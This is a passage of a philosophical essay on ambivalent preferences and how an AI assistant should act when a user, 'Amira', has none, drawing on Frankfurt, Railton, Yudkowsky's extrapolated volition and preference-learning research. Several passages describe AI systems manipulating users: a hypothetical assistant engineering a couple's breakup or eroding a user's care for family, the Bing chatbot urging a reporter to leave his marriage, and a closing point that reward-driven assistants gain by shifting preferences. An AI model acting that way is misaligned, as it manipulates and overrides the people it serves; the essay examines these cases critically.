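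But the experiments don't show that people have no preferences until someone asks. Every student in the keyboard experiment would presumably have preferred to pay less for the keyboard. The bets were almost equally valuable, the faces belonged to strangers, and few students can have had a firm view about Ariely's poetry. Someone who doesn't notice when photographs of two strangers are swapped would notice if the photographs were of her own children. The political results are harder to dismiss, though a voter can have a strong attachment to a party and only a vague opinion about petrol tax.

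It isn't clear whether Amira would be easier or harder to influence. She has thought about her evenings for a year, so if an assistant showed her a false record of her telling it to put her family first, she would probably remember that she had never managed to say so. But she also has sincere reasons for both answers. If she accepted the record, she could defend it without inventing anything, and nobody listening would notice that something was wrong. This is a guess, because the researchers did not set out to recruit people like her.

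### What people say and what they scroll through

Online platforms collect a very large amount of evidence about people's preferences, most of it from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can only see what they do. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The impulsive side can keep her scrolling whether or not the reflective side wants to stop, but her welfare is only what the reflective side gets out of using the platform.

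A long session can then mean that the user is enjoying worthwhile posts or that she is stuck. She will stay longer whether the platform makes its posts more worthwhile or harder to put down, but the first change leaves her better off and the second leaves her worse off. The platform can't tell which has happened by measuring time. In the model, engagement can keep rising until her reflective side decides that she can only avoid getting stuck by never starting a session, and she quits altogether.

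In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared how people behave on Twitter with what they say. About 800 users rated posts that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and posts they would have seen in a newest-first feed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the newest-first feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the political posts in the newest-first feed. Across all subjects, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection.

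For users like Tess, though not for all users, a system should generally believe what they say and discount what they do. Suppose a man scrolls until one in the morning, is annoyed with himself, and says in a survey that he would like to see fewer angry posts. He has taken a side in his own conflict and reported it, and his scrolling is evidence of a desire he rejects. Even in cases like this there are exceptions, since people sometimes give the answer they think a sensible person would give, and someone who claims to want documentaries may be content with quiz shows.

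Nadia spends an hour every evening reading furious political posts. She thinks citizens should know what their opponents are saying, and she is glad she doesn't look away. She also wants calm evenings with her husband, and thinks the reading spoils them. She accepts both wishes and has not decided which should take priority. If asked in a survey whether she wants posts like these, she might say no after a quarrel at home and yes on the morning of an election.

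In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, we would have to assign one of Nadia's wishes to her impulsive side and the other to her reflective side. Neither assignment is right, because she accepts both wishes on reflection. We could place the whole conflict within the reflective side, but in the model that side has a definite view of how much each post is worth to her. When her statements favour calm and her behaviour favours the argument, each is evidence of a wish she accepts. If the system discounts her behaviour as temptation, it favours her wish for calm, although she has not chosen between the two.

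Milli and colleagues also looked at what would happen if the platform ranked posts by what users said they wanted. Users would see less anger and less hostility to opponents, but they might also see fewer views they disagreed with. That may be no loss to a man who only wants to stop quarrelling with strangers, but Nadia would lose something she values, even though the ranking was based on her own answers.

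She makes her statements when she is calm and can consider her life as a whole, which is a reason to trust them over a choice she makes when she is exhausted. But it is not a reason to trust them over her choices in general, because many of those are calm as well. She may sit down to the evening's arguments deliberately, for reasons she could explain to anyone. Nadia's considered statements, like Amira's, can also conflict with each other.

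A person can make up her mind by stating what she wants, but not by scrolling. Nadia may be doing this when she says "block the news after nine", rather than only describing a wish. If so, she now has a preference that she did not have a minute earlier, and a system would be right to block the news, even though a survey the day before could not have found that preference.

We can't tell from Nadia's words alone whether she has decided or has only reported her stronger wish of the moment. Mr. X told his doctors plainly that he wanted to stay on the ventilator. It would help to know how Nadia feels the next evening, when she wants to read the news again. If she has decided, she will regard that wish as a temptation and may be grateful for the block. If she hasn't, she will want the news as sincerely as she wanted the calm, and will ask the system to unblock it.

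## Would more reflection produce a real preference?

A year of choices and a direct question have not revealed which evening Amira wants. Perhaps she needs to know more or think harder. People's desires often improve when they learn something. A thirsty woman no longer wants a glass of water once she hears that it contains poison. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds the case of a philosopher who wants to become a lifeguard until he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. These examples suggest that what a person really wants is what she would want if she knew all the facts and had thought them through. If so, Amira might have a real preference without ever having taken a side.

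### The ideal advisor

Peter Railton gave this idea a well-known form in 1986. On his account, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. One of his examples is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so his better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. The informed self acts as an advisor, who may not need a map because she knows the roads, but would still want the actual person to carry one. Norlin (1995) adds that the advisor has to imagine the person's possible lives as well as understand them intellectually.

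Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, which may not be what she wants. Sarch (2010) argues against the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. If he is right, the advisor may be a poor guide to what is good for a person but could still be a good guide to what the person wants.

Amira's advisor would know whether the book will be any good and what the children will remember of these Fridays in thirty years. This could settle the matter if the book were hopeless, because Amira might then gladly stop writing. But suppose the book will be good and the children will remember the dinners fondly. The advisor then knows what each evening offers but still has to decide how many dinners a chapter is worth, the question Amira couldn't answer.

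It is also unclear who the advisor would be. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) asks how, when choosing between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, we can compare the loves and hates of the different people we would become. She argues that no single point of view allows a person to appreciate all her possible lives, because how a life strikes her depends on her personality. The philosopher David Sobel made a similar objection in 1994. Part of the experience of an Amish life, for example, is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an advisor who remembers them can't experience that life as an Amish person does. We could imagine an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But her verdict might depend on the personality she had when she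 recovered them.

These objections matter less for small choices. Amira has spent 26 evenings on each option, and her advisor could appreciate both without becoming very different from her. Over twenty years, though, the Fridays add up, and Amira may care about different things if she has written four books than if she has written none.

Rosati also denies that the advisor's judgements have authority over the person she advises. On Beaulieu's (1997) reading of this objection, the theory identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that we can count her ideals among her motives. This works well for Tess, whose advisor would take her resolution into account and recommend the family evening. But Amira wants to be both a devoted mother and a serious writer, and these ideals still conflict when both are counted.

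The philosopher Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealised desires have both overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in such theories. The cases so far involve at least two of these roles. Telling the thirsty woman about the poison helps her get what she already wants, a safe drink. Amira's advisor would have to settle a conflict between two things that Amira wants for their own sake, and correcting her factual mistakes may not do that.

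### Extrapolating what people want

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a similar idea as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To find people's volitions on harder questions, the AI would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would also allow for how they would influence one another as they matured. It would then act on the wishes people turned out to share.

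Yudkowsky allowed that the predictions might be unclear, even for one person. A volition has "spread" when it is unpredictable, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. It has "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. Amira's volition would have spread if she might settle on either evening, depending on chance, and muddle if she would regret whichever evening she got.

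Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave their options open and wait. He also wants it to give more weight to a predicted "no" than to a predicted "yes". Suppose the AI extrapolates us so far that we can no longer understand our future selves, and predicts that they would probably treasure cheesecake. That may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Yudkowsky described these measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

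Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2023, takes the same approach. If people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If the wishes seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating them. Arbital also discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could predict what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences were circular. But if her answer would vary wildly with how the AI explained this, it should do something simpler, such as letting her choose the toppings.

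So Amira may have no extrapolated wish about her Fridays for an AI to act on, even if the AI extrapolates perfectly. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post about people whose motives conflict, describes the proposal as aimed at the right problem but far from precise enough to build. In its example of extrapolation going too far, someone asks an AI assistant to choose a holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that the person really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to cause the breakup. Yudkowsky had warned human helpers not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, though he thought machines needed different precautions.

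### Children first or work first

Suppose Amira takes a few weeks to think. If she thinks about her children first, she notices how fast the eldest is growing up. The book then seems like something that can wait, and she settles on A, the family evening. If she thinks about the book first, she remembers how much she has given up to write it. She then notices how well the children manage without her, and she settles on B, the evening's work. In both cases she considers the same facts, calmly and without mistakes.

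The weighted scores from earlier can show how this might happen. If $w$ is the weight Amira gives her family side, then

$$A = 3 + 7w, \qquad B = 9 - 5w,$$

and A wins when $w$ is more than 1/2. Suppose she starts at exactly 1/2 and spends alternate weeks thinking about her children and her work. The first week moves the weight by 0.2 towards whichever she is thinking about, and each later week moves it half as far as the week before. If she starts with the children, her weight after two weeks is

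$$0.5 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.6,$$

so A beats B by 7.2 to 6. If she starts with her work, the weight is 0.4, and B beats A by 7 to 5.8. Thinking for longer doesn't help. However many weeks she continues, the weight approaches 0.63 if she starts with the children and 0.37 if she starts with her work.

A friend who starts with a weight of 0.8 would end up near 0.93 or 0.67, depending on the order. She would choose the family evening either way, but the order would affect how strongly she prefers it.

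These numbers are invented, and reflection may not work like this. The order might stop mattering after a night's sleep. If each week's thinking had the same effect as the first, Amira's weight would keep returning to 1/2 and she would never settle. But nothing guarantees that different courses of reflection would have the same result.

The order of the steps in Yudkowsky's proposal may also matter. A commenter on the forum post *CEV* suggests making humanity's wishes coherent before extrapolating them, because coherence becomes harder the more we extrapolate. For Amira, this would mean settling her conflict before she starts reflecting, even though the reflection was supposed to settle it.

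### Which courses of reflection count?

A cautious rule would be that a person has a determinate preference for A only if every acceptable course of reflection would lead her to prefer A. If $R$ is the set of acceptable courses, and $A \succ_r B$ means that she would prefer A after course $r$, the rule requires

$$A \succ_r B \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

Amira's friend meets this condition if the two orders are the only acceptable courses, but Amira doesn't. She meets it for some other pairs. For example, whichever order she follows, she would rather have a family evening without washing-up than one with it.

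The rule's results depend heavily on which courses of reflection count as acceptable. If hypnosis counts, the rule implies that hardly anyone has a determinate preference about anything. If only one course counts, it implies that everyone who would reach a verdict on that course, including Amira, has a determinate preference.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that there is a privileged way to choose a method of reflection. He points out that if we required only full information, to avoid relying on anyone's values, the resulting mind might be nothing like ours. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. This being might have seen something precious, or might have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. Fully informed versions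 of him might also disagree, depending on what they had learned first. If we add requirements such as empathy or a calm mood, we can't justify them by the facts alone. Someone who insisted that Amira reflect in a quiet cottage, away from her children, for example, might already have favoured the book.

Alternatively, Amira could choose the method herself. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about her evenings, and preferences about one's own preferences can settle in several different ways. Carlsmith adds that letting a person choose the method protects her current views about reflection from criticism, even though she might reject them if she thought more.

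We could ask instead which method she would choose after ideal reflection, but then we need to know what ideal reflection is. Bad methods can also win her approval afterwards, so her approval isn't enough. Carlsmith observes that someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. Similarly, if Amira started with her children, she might conclude that a mother ought to start there, and if she started with the book, she might conclude that only someone who takes her work seriously can judge fairly. Yudkowsky allowed for this problem in 2004, when he wrote that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent results, or might all converge.

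One reply is to proceed in small steps, each of which the person already trusts. Amira could catch up on sleep, check her facts, and then ask her rested and better-informed self what to do next. This is sensible and would remove many mistakes. But she would still have to decide where to begin, and her two wishes would lead her to different answers.

Carlsmith also considers tolerating some indeterminacy. His possible selves may disagree about much, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Amira can use the same idea to decide which courses of reflection are acceptable. Both of her wishes give her reason to reject a course that involves lies, exhaustion or a week with a very persuasive publisher, but they give her no shared reason to rule out either starting point. Both orders therefore remain acceptable, and by the cautious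 rule she has no determinate preference between the evenings. Anyone who chose an order for her would in effect be choosing her evening.

### Finding a preference or making one

Amira may still have a preference when she finishes thinking. But she would settle on A if she began with the children and on B if she began with the book. So although she might say that she had discovered what she wanted, it is more accurate to say that she formed the preference while thinking.

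If every acceptable course of reflection would have led Amira to A, it would be more plausible that she discovered a preference she already had, though still not certain. Any sort of careful listening might bring a man to prefer late Beethoven to pop songs, even though he doesn't prefer it yet. Amira's own impression of whether she already preferred A may not help either, because once she has settled on it, she may look back on the year and find signs of that preference everywhere.

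Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both think that people have to create some of their values. Carlsmith imagines someone who tries to do whatever she would do if she had full information. Once she has full information, the rule is no help, because following it just means doing whatever she is going to do, so at some point she has to choose without copying a better-informed self. Yudkowsky doubts that a grand theory will answer humanity's moral questions, so people will have to find the answer "by making the decision". They cannot rely only on what their volitions would decide, because without some other method that decision would depend only on itself.

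Frankfurt takes the phrase "make up one's mind" almost literally. In his Tanner Lectures he describes a decision as something the mind does to itself. People divide their minds when they step back to examine their desires, and reunite them by deciding. But he also holds that nobody can start or stop loving at will, so Amira can't just decide to care less about her book. At most she could arrange her life to make that love more likely to fade. She may only need to settle which love will guide her Fridays, as John did when he chose his family over the priesthood. She might try to decide and realize the following week that she hasn't.

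Frankfurt claims that what a person cares about is a "straightforwardly factual" question, which may seem to leave no room for making a preference. He argues that we have to answer this question before we can answer what she should care about. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so to know whether it is important we must already know which differences are important, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks we can stop this regress only by looking at what the person actually cares about.

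This fits Frankfurt's view of ambivalence, because it can be a fact that Amira cares about both her family and her book even if there is no fact about how she ranks them. In the same lectures, he says that people are often so ambivalent that we can't say without qualification that they love something or that they don't. To keep the discussion simple, he then stipulates that the lovers he describes are always wholehearted.

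In two footnotes, Frankfurt allows that his theory might need to refer to what a person would care about if she were properly acquainted with it, and says that this question would also be straightforwardly factual. He may be right about caring, since Amira would care about both her family and her book however she reflected. But his claim can't be extended to which of them she would put first. It may be a fact that she would put her family first if she began by thinking about the children, and her work first if she began with the book. There need not be a further fact about which she would put first if she just became better acquainted with both. Similarly, there may be no fact about where someone would end up if she walked for an hour, because she could walk in any direction.

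Frankfurt does not expect reflection to settle every conflict. He discusses someone who loves both worldly success and peace of mind, and says that learning more about the two will "often" reveal which she loves more. He thinks that once people have learned all they can about themselves and the things they love, there is nothing else for them to get right. In a final footnote, he accepts that some conflicts within a person may be irreducible. Someone with such a conflict must either separate one part of herself radically from the other or live with the turmoil.

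### Looking back

Suppose Amira spends every Friday in spring with her family, for no particular reason, and in summer decides to put her family first. She then says she was right to go home in spring. But the preference she appeals to did not exist in spring, and if she had spent the spring writing, she might have said she was right to work. Rosati points out that whichever life we choose, we will come to value some of the activities and experiences it brings. If Amira would have approved of either choice afterwards, her approval is no evidence that one was better.

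Hindsight is more useful to Fred. Yudkowsky notes that if Fred takes the empty box, he will wish he had taken the other, and if he takes the one with the diamond, he will be satisfied. We can compare him with someone who grows to like whatever she chooses, and with the person who has a muddled wish for a banana. For the person with the muddled wish, A is getting the banana and B is not getting it.

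| | Looking back after A | Looking back after B |
|---|---|---|
| Fred, with the diamond in box B | Wishes he had taken B | Is glad he took B |
| Someone who grows to like what she chooses | Is glad she chose A | Is glad she chose B |
| Someone with a muddled wish for a banana | Wishes for B | Wishes for A |

Only Fred's reactions favour the same option in both columns. They also reflect something he wanted when he chose, since he was already hoping for the diamond. If Amira would be glad of either evening, or would regret either, her later feelings can't show which one she should have chosen.

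The preference she forms in summer is still her own, and it gives her a reason to go home from then on. She can be glad about the spring and see those Fridays as the start of the life she has chosen. She did nothing wrong by going home, because she had no preference for the other evening. But she can't truthfully say she was doing what she really wanted all along. And if her husband had filled her spring Fridays with family dinners until she came to prefer them, her later approval would not prove he had known what she wanted, because he would have helped to create the preference he was using to justify himself.

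## What should an AI system do when there is no settled preference?

Suppose Amira's calendar assistant has correctly worked out that she has no preference between spending Friday evening with her family and spending it at her desk. It could try to help her decide, choose for her, suggest another plan or leave the evening blank. If being torn is bad for people, as Frankfurt thinks, the assistant's designers have a reason to make it press her to decide. In passages that Feldman and Hazlett quote, Frankfurt calls ambivalence "a disease of the will" and says that a healthy will is unified.

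### Is ambivalence a disease?

Frankfurt calls ambivalence "an enemy of truth", partly objecting to it because it leaves no truth about what the person wants. Feldman and Hazlett reply that people are not generally better off when there are more facts about them. A man's life does not get worse when he becomes a borderline case of baldness and then improve once he is definitely bald. The lack of a fact about what Amira wants makes it harder for an assistant to plan her evening, but it doesn't follow that she is worse off.

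Frankfurt also compares a divided will to a pair of contradictory beliefs. But inconsistent beliefs are often harmless. An author can believe every sentence in her book and still reasonably believe that it contains a mistake. Being torn can be painful, but so can things that are good for us, such as exercise, and taking a side may hurt more. If Sergio broke up with David and disowned his affection for him, he might still long for David and be miserable.

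Frankfurt's best argument is that a divided will moves people in contrary directions and so keeps them from getting things done. Feldman and Hazlett answer that an ambivalent person can still weigh the pros and cons and choose. They add that Sergio's fickleness may be more of a problem for David than for Sergio. Their answer overlooks that many of the things people want take years of effort in one direction. Someone torn between living in Lisbon and living in Leeds, who moves every eight months, may end up with no close friends in either city, although she wanted a settled life in both. Her ambivalence is bad for her by the standard of each wish. Amira is luckier, because by alternating she gets a decent family life and a book, though the book takes longer to write.

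Feldman and Hazlett also argue that ambivalence can be good for a person. They describe a man from an Inuit community in Canada who loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt, and who comes to care just as deeply about animals while at college. When he goes home for the summer, he can't decide whether to join the hunt. He thinks wholehearted hunters and wholehearted activists are both missing something. If the traditions and the animals are both valuable, his ambivalence shows that he recognizes this, and it may also protect him from fanaticism. Feldman and Hazlett add that he would no longer be himself if he took a side. This is less convincing because, as Velleman pointed out, people can give up what they care about most and still be the same people.

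These arguments defeat the claim that wholeheartedness is normally better for a person, but many people would still be better off deciding. Frankfurt grants that it is sometimes reasonable to be drawn in several directions, and denies only that this is ever desirable for its own sake. So the designers cannot assume either that Amira needs to resolve her ambivalence or that she can leave it unresolved.

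Gunnarsson defends a more extreme position. Brasco, the undercover agent who comes to value life in the Mafia, could reject one of his two lives or look for a compromise, but he could also keep both and go on trying to decide, which Gunnarsson calls radical ambivalence. He might be a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends. Gunnarsson argues that this is sometimes the only way to be true to oneself, though he leaves open whether it is right all things considered. In Brasco's case it plainly isn't, because his crimes would harm other people. Amira's alternating Fridays do much less harm. If she goes on thinking about which should come first, she is doing roughly what Gunnarsson recommends, and an assistant that tried to end her conflict might take away something she has reason to keep.

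### Which Amira would it serve?

Even an assistant that leaves Amira's conflict alone has to do something on Fridays, and its designers would probably say that it should do what she wants. *The self-unalignment problem* explains why this instruction is incomplete. Alignment is a relation between a system and a person, so we can also ask whether a person is aligned with herself. Amira isn't, because whether she works or goes home, she acts against one of the wishes she accepts.

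The post models a person without a settled preference as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns those goals into action. The parts need not be agents themselves. An AI system could serve the choices the process produces, the parts that go into it, or a model of the whole arrangement.

If the assistant serves Amira's resulting choices, it inherits the faults of the process that produces them, and that process may regularly neglect one of her wishes. The assistant may also learn that changing the process is the easiest way to win her approval. In the post's example, someone asks an AI assistant to help him be more productive at work. He would get more done if he cared less about his friends, his family, sport and art, so the assistant starts making him care less. It might understand that he doesn't "really want" this and do it anyway, because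 it makes him more productive, as he asked.

An assistant that serves the parts directly can make the opposite mistake of overriding the person's own way of combining them. The assistant that booked a horrible holiday to break up a couple did this.

The remaining approach is to train a large model on everything about a person and hope that it captures her goals, her beliefs and the way she combines them. The post describes this as the default result of ignoring the problem. It is unclear what should happen next, but presumably the designers would give the modelled person more computing power so that she could think further. Some of her values may be easier to represent or calculate than others. For Amira, "finish the chapter" is simpler than "be the kind of mother they can talk to". If the simpler goal gains more from the extra computing power, the result depends more on how easily each goal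 can be represented or calculated than on what Amira originally wanted.

Amira's preferences about her own preferences may not settle which part of her should win. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that appealing to them moves the conflict up a level, where there may be many stable outcomes, possibly infinitely many. She could come to put her children first and approve of being someone who does, or put her book first and approve of that. Either combination would be stable, but nothing in it would show that she should have arrived at it.

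The post also criticises a mathematical answer. The AI researcher Andrew Critch considered a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. He proved that if no other policy would be better for all of them than the machine's, that policy must tend over time to favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose Amira's work side expects the book to be done by spring and her family side expects it to take three more years. If it does take three years, the assistant would give more and more weight to her family side. The post calls this result "somewhat cruel", because a part of a person could lose influence for being bad at forecasting.

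The difficulty also arises when a person has no obvious inner conflict. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, and the chatbot gave him one. The post uses the case to argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some interpretation of what a person wants, so designers who have not chosen an interpretation could end up with a system that does almost anything.

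### Adding up the two sides

If the designers decide to serve both of Amira's wishes, they still need a rule for combining the earlier scores from her family and work sides. These were 10 and 3 for the family evening (A), and 4 and 9 for the evening's work (B). Averaging them gives a tie. Choosing the option whose lower score is higher, so that neither side does too badly, gives B.

The results of both rules also depend on the units. If the designers double all of the family side's scores, averaging picks A and the lower-score rule still picks B. If they double the work side's scores instead, the lower-score rule picks A. If Amira prefers an option only when both sides do, her choices can't show which scale is right, so the designers' choice of units would determine how she spends her evening.

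The designers could avoid this by multiplying the two scores, as some theories of bargaining do. A gets 30 and B gets 36. Doubling one side's scores doubles both products, so B wins either way. But the products depend on where zero is. In bargaining theory, zero is usually what each party gets if they fail to agree. For Amira it would be whatever happens on a Friday when she doesn't decide, and the designers would have to work out how bad that is from each side's point of view.

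Sometimes it is better to look for another option. Suppose the assistant finds a library that stays open late on Fridays, with a café and a room full of comics. The children would love it, and Amira could write for two hours while they read. Call this evening C, and suppose it scores 7 on each side.

| | Average | Lower score | Average with family scores doubled | Lower score with family scores doubled |
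|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the family evening | 6.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 3 |
| B, the evening's work | 6.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| C, the library | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 7 |

C wins under both rules on the original scale, but when the family scores are doubled, averaging picks A and the lower-score rule picks B. So a compromise doesn't remove the problem of scale.

A better argument for the library compares it with alternating. If Amira keeps alternating, her evenings will average 7 for her family side and 6 for her work side. The library scores 7 for both, which is just as good for her family side and better for her work side, whatever units we use. Both sides therefore have reason to accept the library instead of alternating, provided that each Friday there over a month is as good as the first.

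A new option is most likely to help when circumstances cause the conflict, as Amira's shortage of free evenings does. Frankfurt, in a passage Feldman and Hazlett quote, says that an ambivalent person's opposed tendencies do not merely "happen to conflict on account of contingent circumstances". By that test, Amira might not be ambivalent. Feldman and Hazlett reject the test because almost no one would count as ambivalent, not even a smoker who is torn only because tobacco happens to be bad for her. But the distinction is still useful to an assistant, which could reasonably look for a café where Amira can write beside her children. Offering the whale hunter a robot whale would miss the point, because he wants his community to hunt a real whale and also wants that whale to live.

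Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions in which weighing values is a separate step. A person evaluates her options in several ways, commensurates the results (puts them on a common scale) where she can, and then decides. The second step leaves any options she can't compare unranked. She may also deal with the conflict by adopting a rule instead of scoring each option. Amira might decide, for example, to have at least two family evenings a month and otherwise write as much as possible. A system could follow that rule without learning how many chapters a dinner is worth to her. But the rule has to come from her, and many ambivalent people don't have one.

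### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Designers could at least stop forcing people to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two courses of action say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Developers commonly throw away a comparison when someone can't choose, but Drago and colleagues keep it because it shows where that person's objectives conflict.

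Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model. For someone with two objectives, let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be how much better X is than Y on each. The possible answers then get these scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{X is better:} &\quad (\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/2\\
\text{Y is better:} &\quad -(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/2\\
\text{equal:} &\quad \alpha\\
\text{incomparable:} &\quad \gamma\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|/\sqrt{2}+\beta
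\end{aligned}
$$

The chance of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ represents how sensitive she is to conflict.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Then Amira answers "incomparable" 88% of the time when we ask her to compare A and B. If the children promise to wash up, which adds a point to both of her scores for the family evening, she still gives that answer 84% of the time. But when we ask her to compare the family evening with and without the promise, she says "incomparable" only 7% of the time, and her most common answer is that the evening with the promise is better. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model could not fit this pattern. Ida's most common answer about A and B would be that they are equal, and the promise would change that answer.

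So a system can use the extra answer to distinguish an ambivalent person from an indifferent one, but not to work out how to choose for her. In the model, whenever Amira names a better option, she is guided by the sum of her two scores. If she names one when comparing B with the improved family evening, she picks the family evening 88% of the time. Drago and colleagues prove that her answers determine this sum, but that is because the model assumes her answers depend on it. A developer who then trained a system to maximise the sum would be back to averaging. The alternative is to work out a range of plans that no other plan beats on both objectives, but someone would still have to pick one.

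Even an unlimited number of honest answers would also not show whether Amira is deeply divided or only mildly divided and quick to say "incomparable". Suppose we move each evening's two scores closer together, to 0.4 times their original distance from their average, and make $\gamma$ 2.5 times as large. The model then predicts exactly the same answers, but a system that uses the lower-score rule can make a different choice. Earlier we gave an evening split between the table and the desk a 6 and a 5, so by that rule it beats B, which gets a 4 and a 9. After the change, the split evening gets 5.7 and 5.3 and B gets 5.5 and 7.5, so B wins.

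Drago and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They assume that the designers already know how many objectives a person has, as they might with speed and safety in a self-driving car. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers. People can also answer "incomparable" because the question was unclear, a possibility the researchers set aside. When many answers are "incomparable", the fitting procedure may settle on a poor solution that more data won't correct, although they give a method that avoids this for two objectives.

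Offering the extra answer is still reasonable, because people seem to use such an option sensibly, as Nielsen and Rigotti found with gambles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representing preferences in ways that can leave gaps, for instance by giving each option several scores or a range of scores, so that the system can show a person where her choice is hard. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and emigrating to a secure country without political freedom. Giving each country a single score would hide this difficulty from her.

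### Acting, asking or waiting

Once an assistant knows that Amira has no preference, acting only where both of her sides agree may seem safest. It could then choose the family evening without washing-up over the one with it, but could never choose between home and work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a related rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues' work on people whose preferences change over time. The rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend it in practice.

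The rule gives the assistant more guidance in Amira's case, because her two sides agree about what is worst. Suppose that when nothing is on her calendar she ends up clearing out the garage, which gets a 2 from her family side and a 1 from her work side. Each side ranks this below working and going home. So the rule doesn't settle whether she should work or go home, but it gives the assistant a reason not to leave her evening blank.

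Delay can do harm in the same way. Suppose each hour of indecision takes a point off both scores. If she waits an hour, going home gets her 9 and 2 instead of 10 and 3, and working gets her 3 and 8 instead of 4 and 9. Whatever she ends up doing, both scores would have been higher if she had started sooner. The hour is worth it only if it might help her make up her mind, or if it matters to her that she decides for herself.

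Kanwal and Tran recommend that when a person's preferences are uncertain or in conflict, a system should protect her future options. This is good advice when one choice is reversible and the other isn't. Mr. X's doctors could keep him on the ventilator and withdraw it later, but they could not withdraw it and then change their minds. Still, every day on it went against one of his wishes, which was to be spared that kind of life. Waiting can also remove options. If a woman of 42 is torn about having a child and keeps following an assistant's advice to wait, she will eventually be unable to conceive.

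Asking is often better than waiting, as long as the question leaves room for "I can't say". The assistant could also ask Amira how she would like the choice to be made, since she may have a clear view about that even if she has no preference between the evenings. Perhaps she would like to alternate, or to hear by Wednesday what is possible on Friday, or to have her husband choose when she is tired. If so, the assistant can do what she wants without pretending to know which evening she prefers. It should also avoid asking too often, because someone who gets the same question every week may answer just to make it go away.

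There is also a case for leaving the decision with Amira even when she finds it hard. An assistant can book the evening, but it can't make the kind of commitment that Chang thinks a person can make when her options are on a par. A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* argues that thinking and arguing about values is itself part of what people value, so their self-knowledge isn't the only reason for an AI system to leave such decisions to them. This applies more to how Amira wants to live than to a particular Friday, since she would soon tire of having to settle every trivial choice.

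Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers should build assistants to meet the standards that go with their role, rather than to satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good human assistant, for example, would mention to Amira on Tuesday that Friday was free, suggest the library, and book something sensible if she hadn't replied by the time the restaurant needed an answer. He wouldn't conclude from the booking that she had put her family first. Unlike preference satisfaction, this approach can guide the system when a preference is missing. People will still disagree, because an assistant that one person finds tactful may seem useless to another, but they can at least discuss this and choose between assistants.

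A sensible default can still cause trouble later. Suppose the assistant books a family evening whenever Amira doesn't reply, and she usually goes along with it. If it then adds those evenings to its record of her choices, it will soon seem to have strong evidence that she prefers her family. To avoid this, it would have to mark the evenings it chose itself and leave them out when it estimates what she wants. Even that may not be enough, because the evenings might change what Amira wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Amira's two wishes are strong, but her ranking of them is highly uncertain.

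### How a system can gain by tipping the balance

So far the assistant has influenced Amira only by accident. But if its designers reward it for satisfying her preferences, it has an incentive to change those preferences. If $w$ is again the weight she gives her family side, the family evening scores $3 + 7w$ and the evening of work scores $9 - 5w$.

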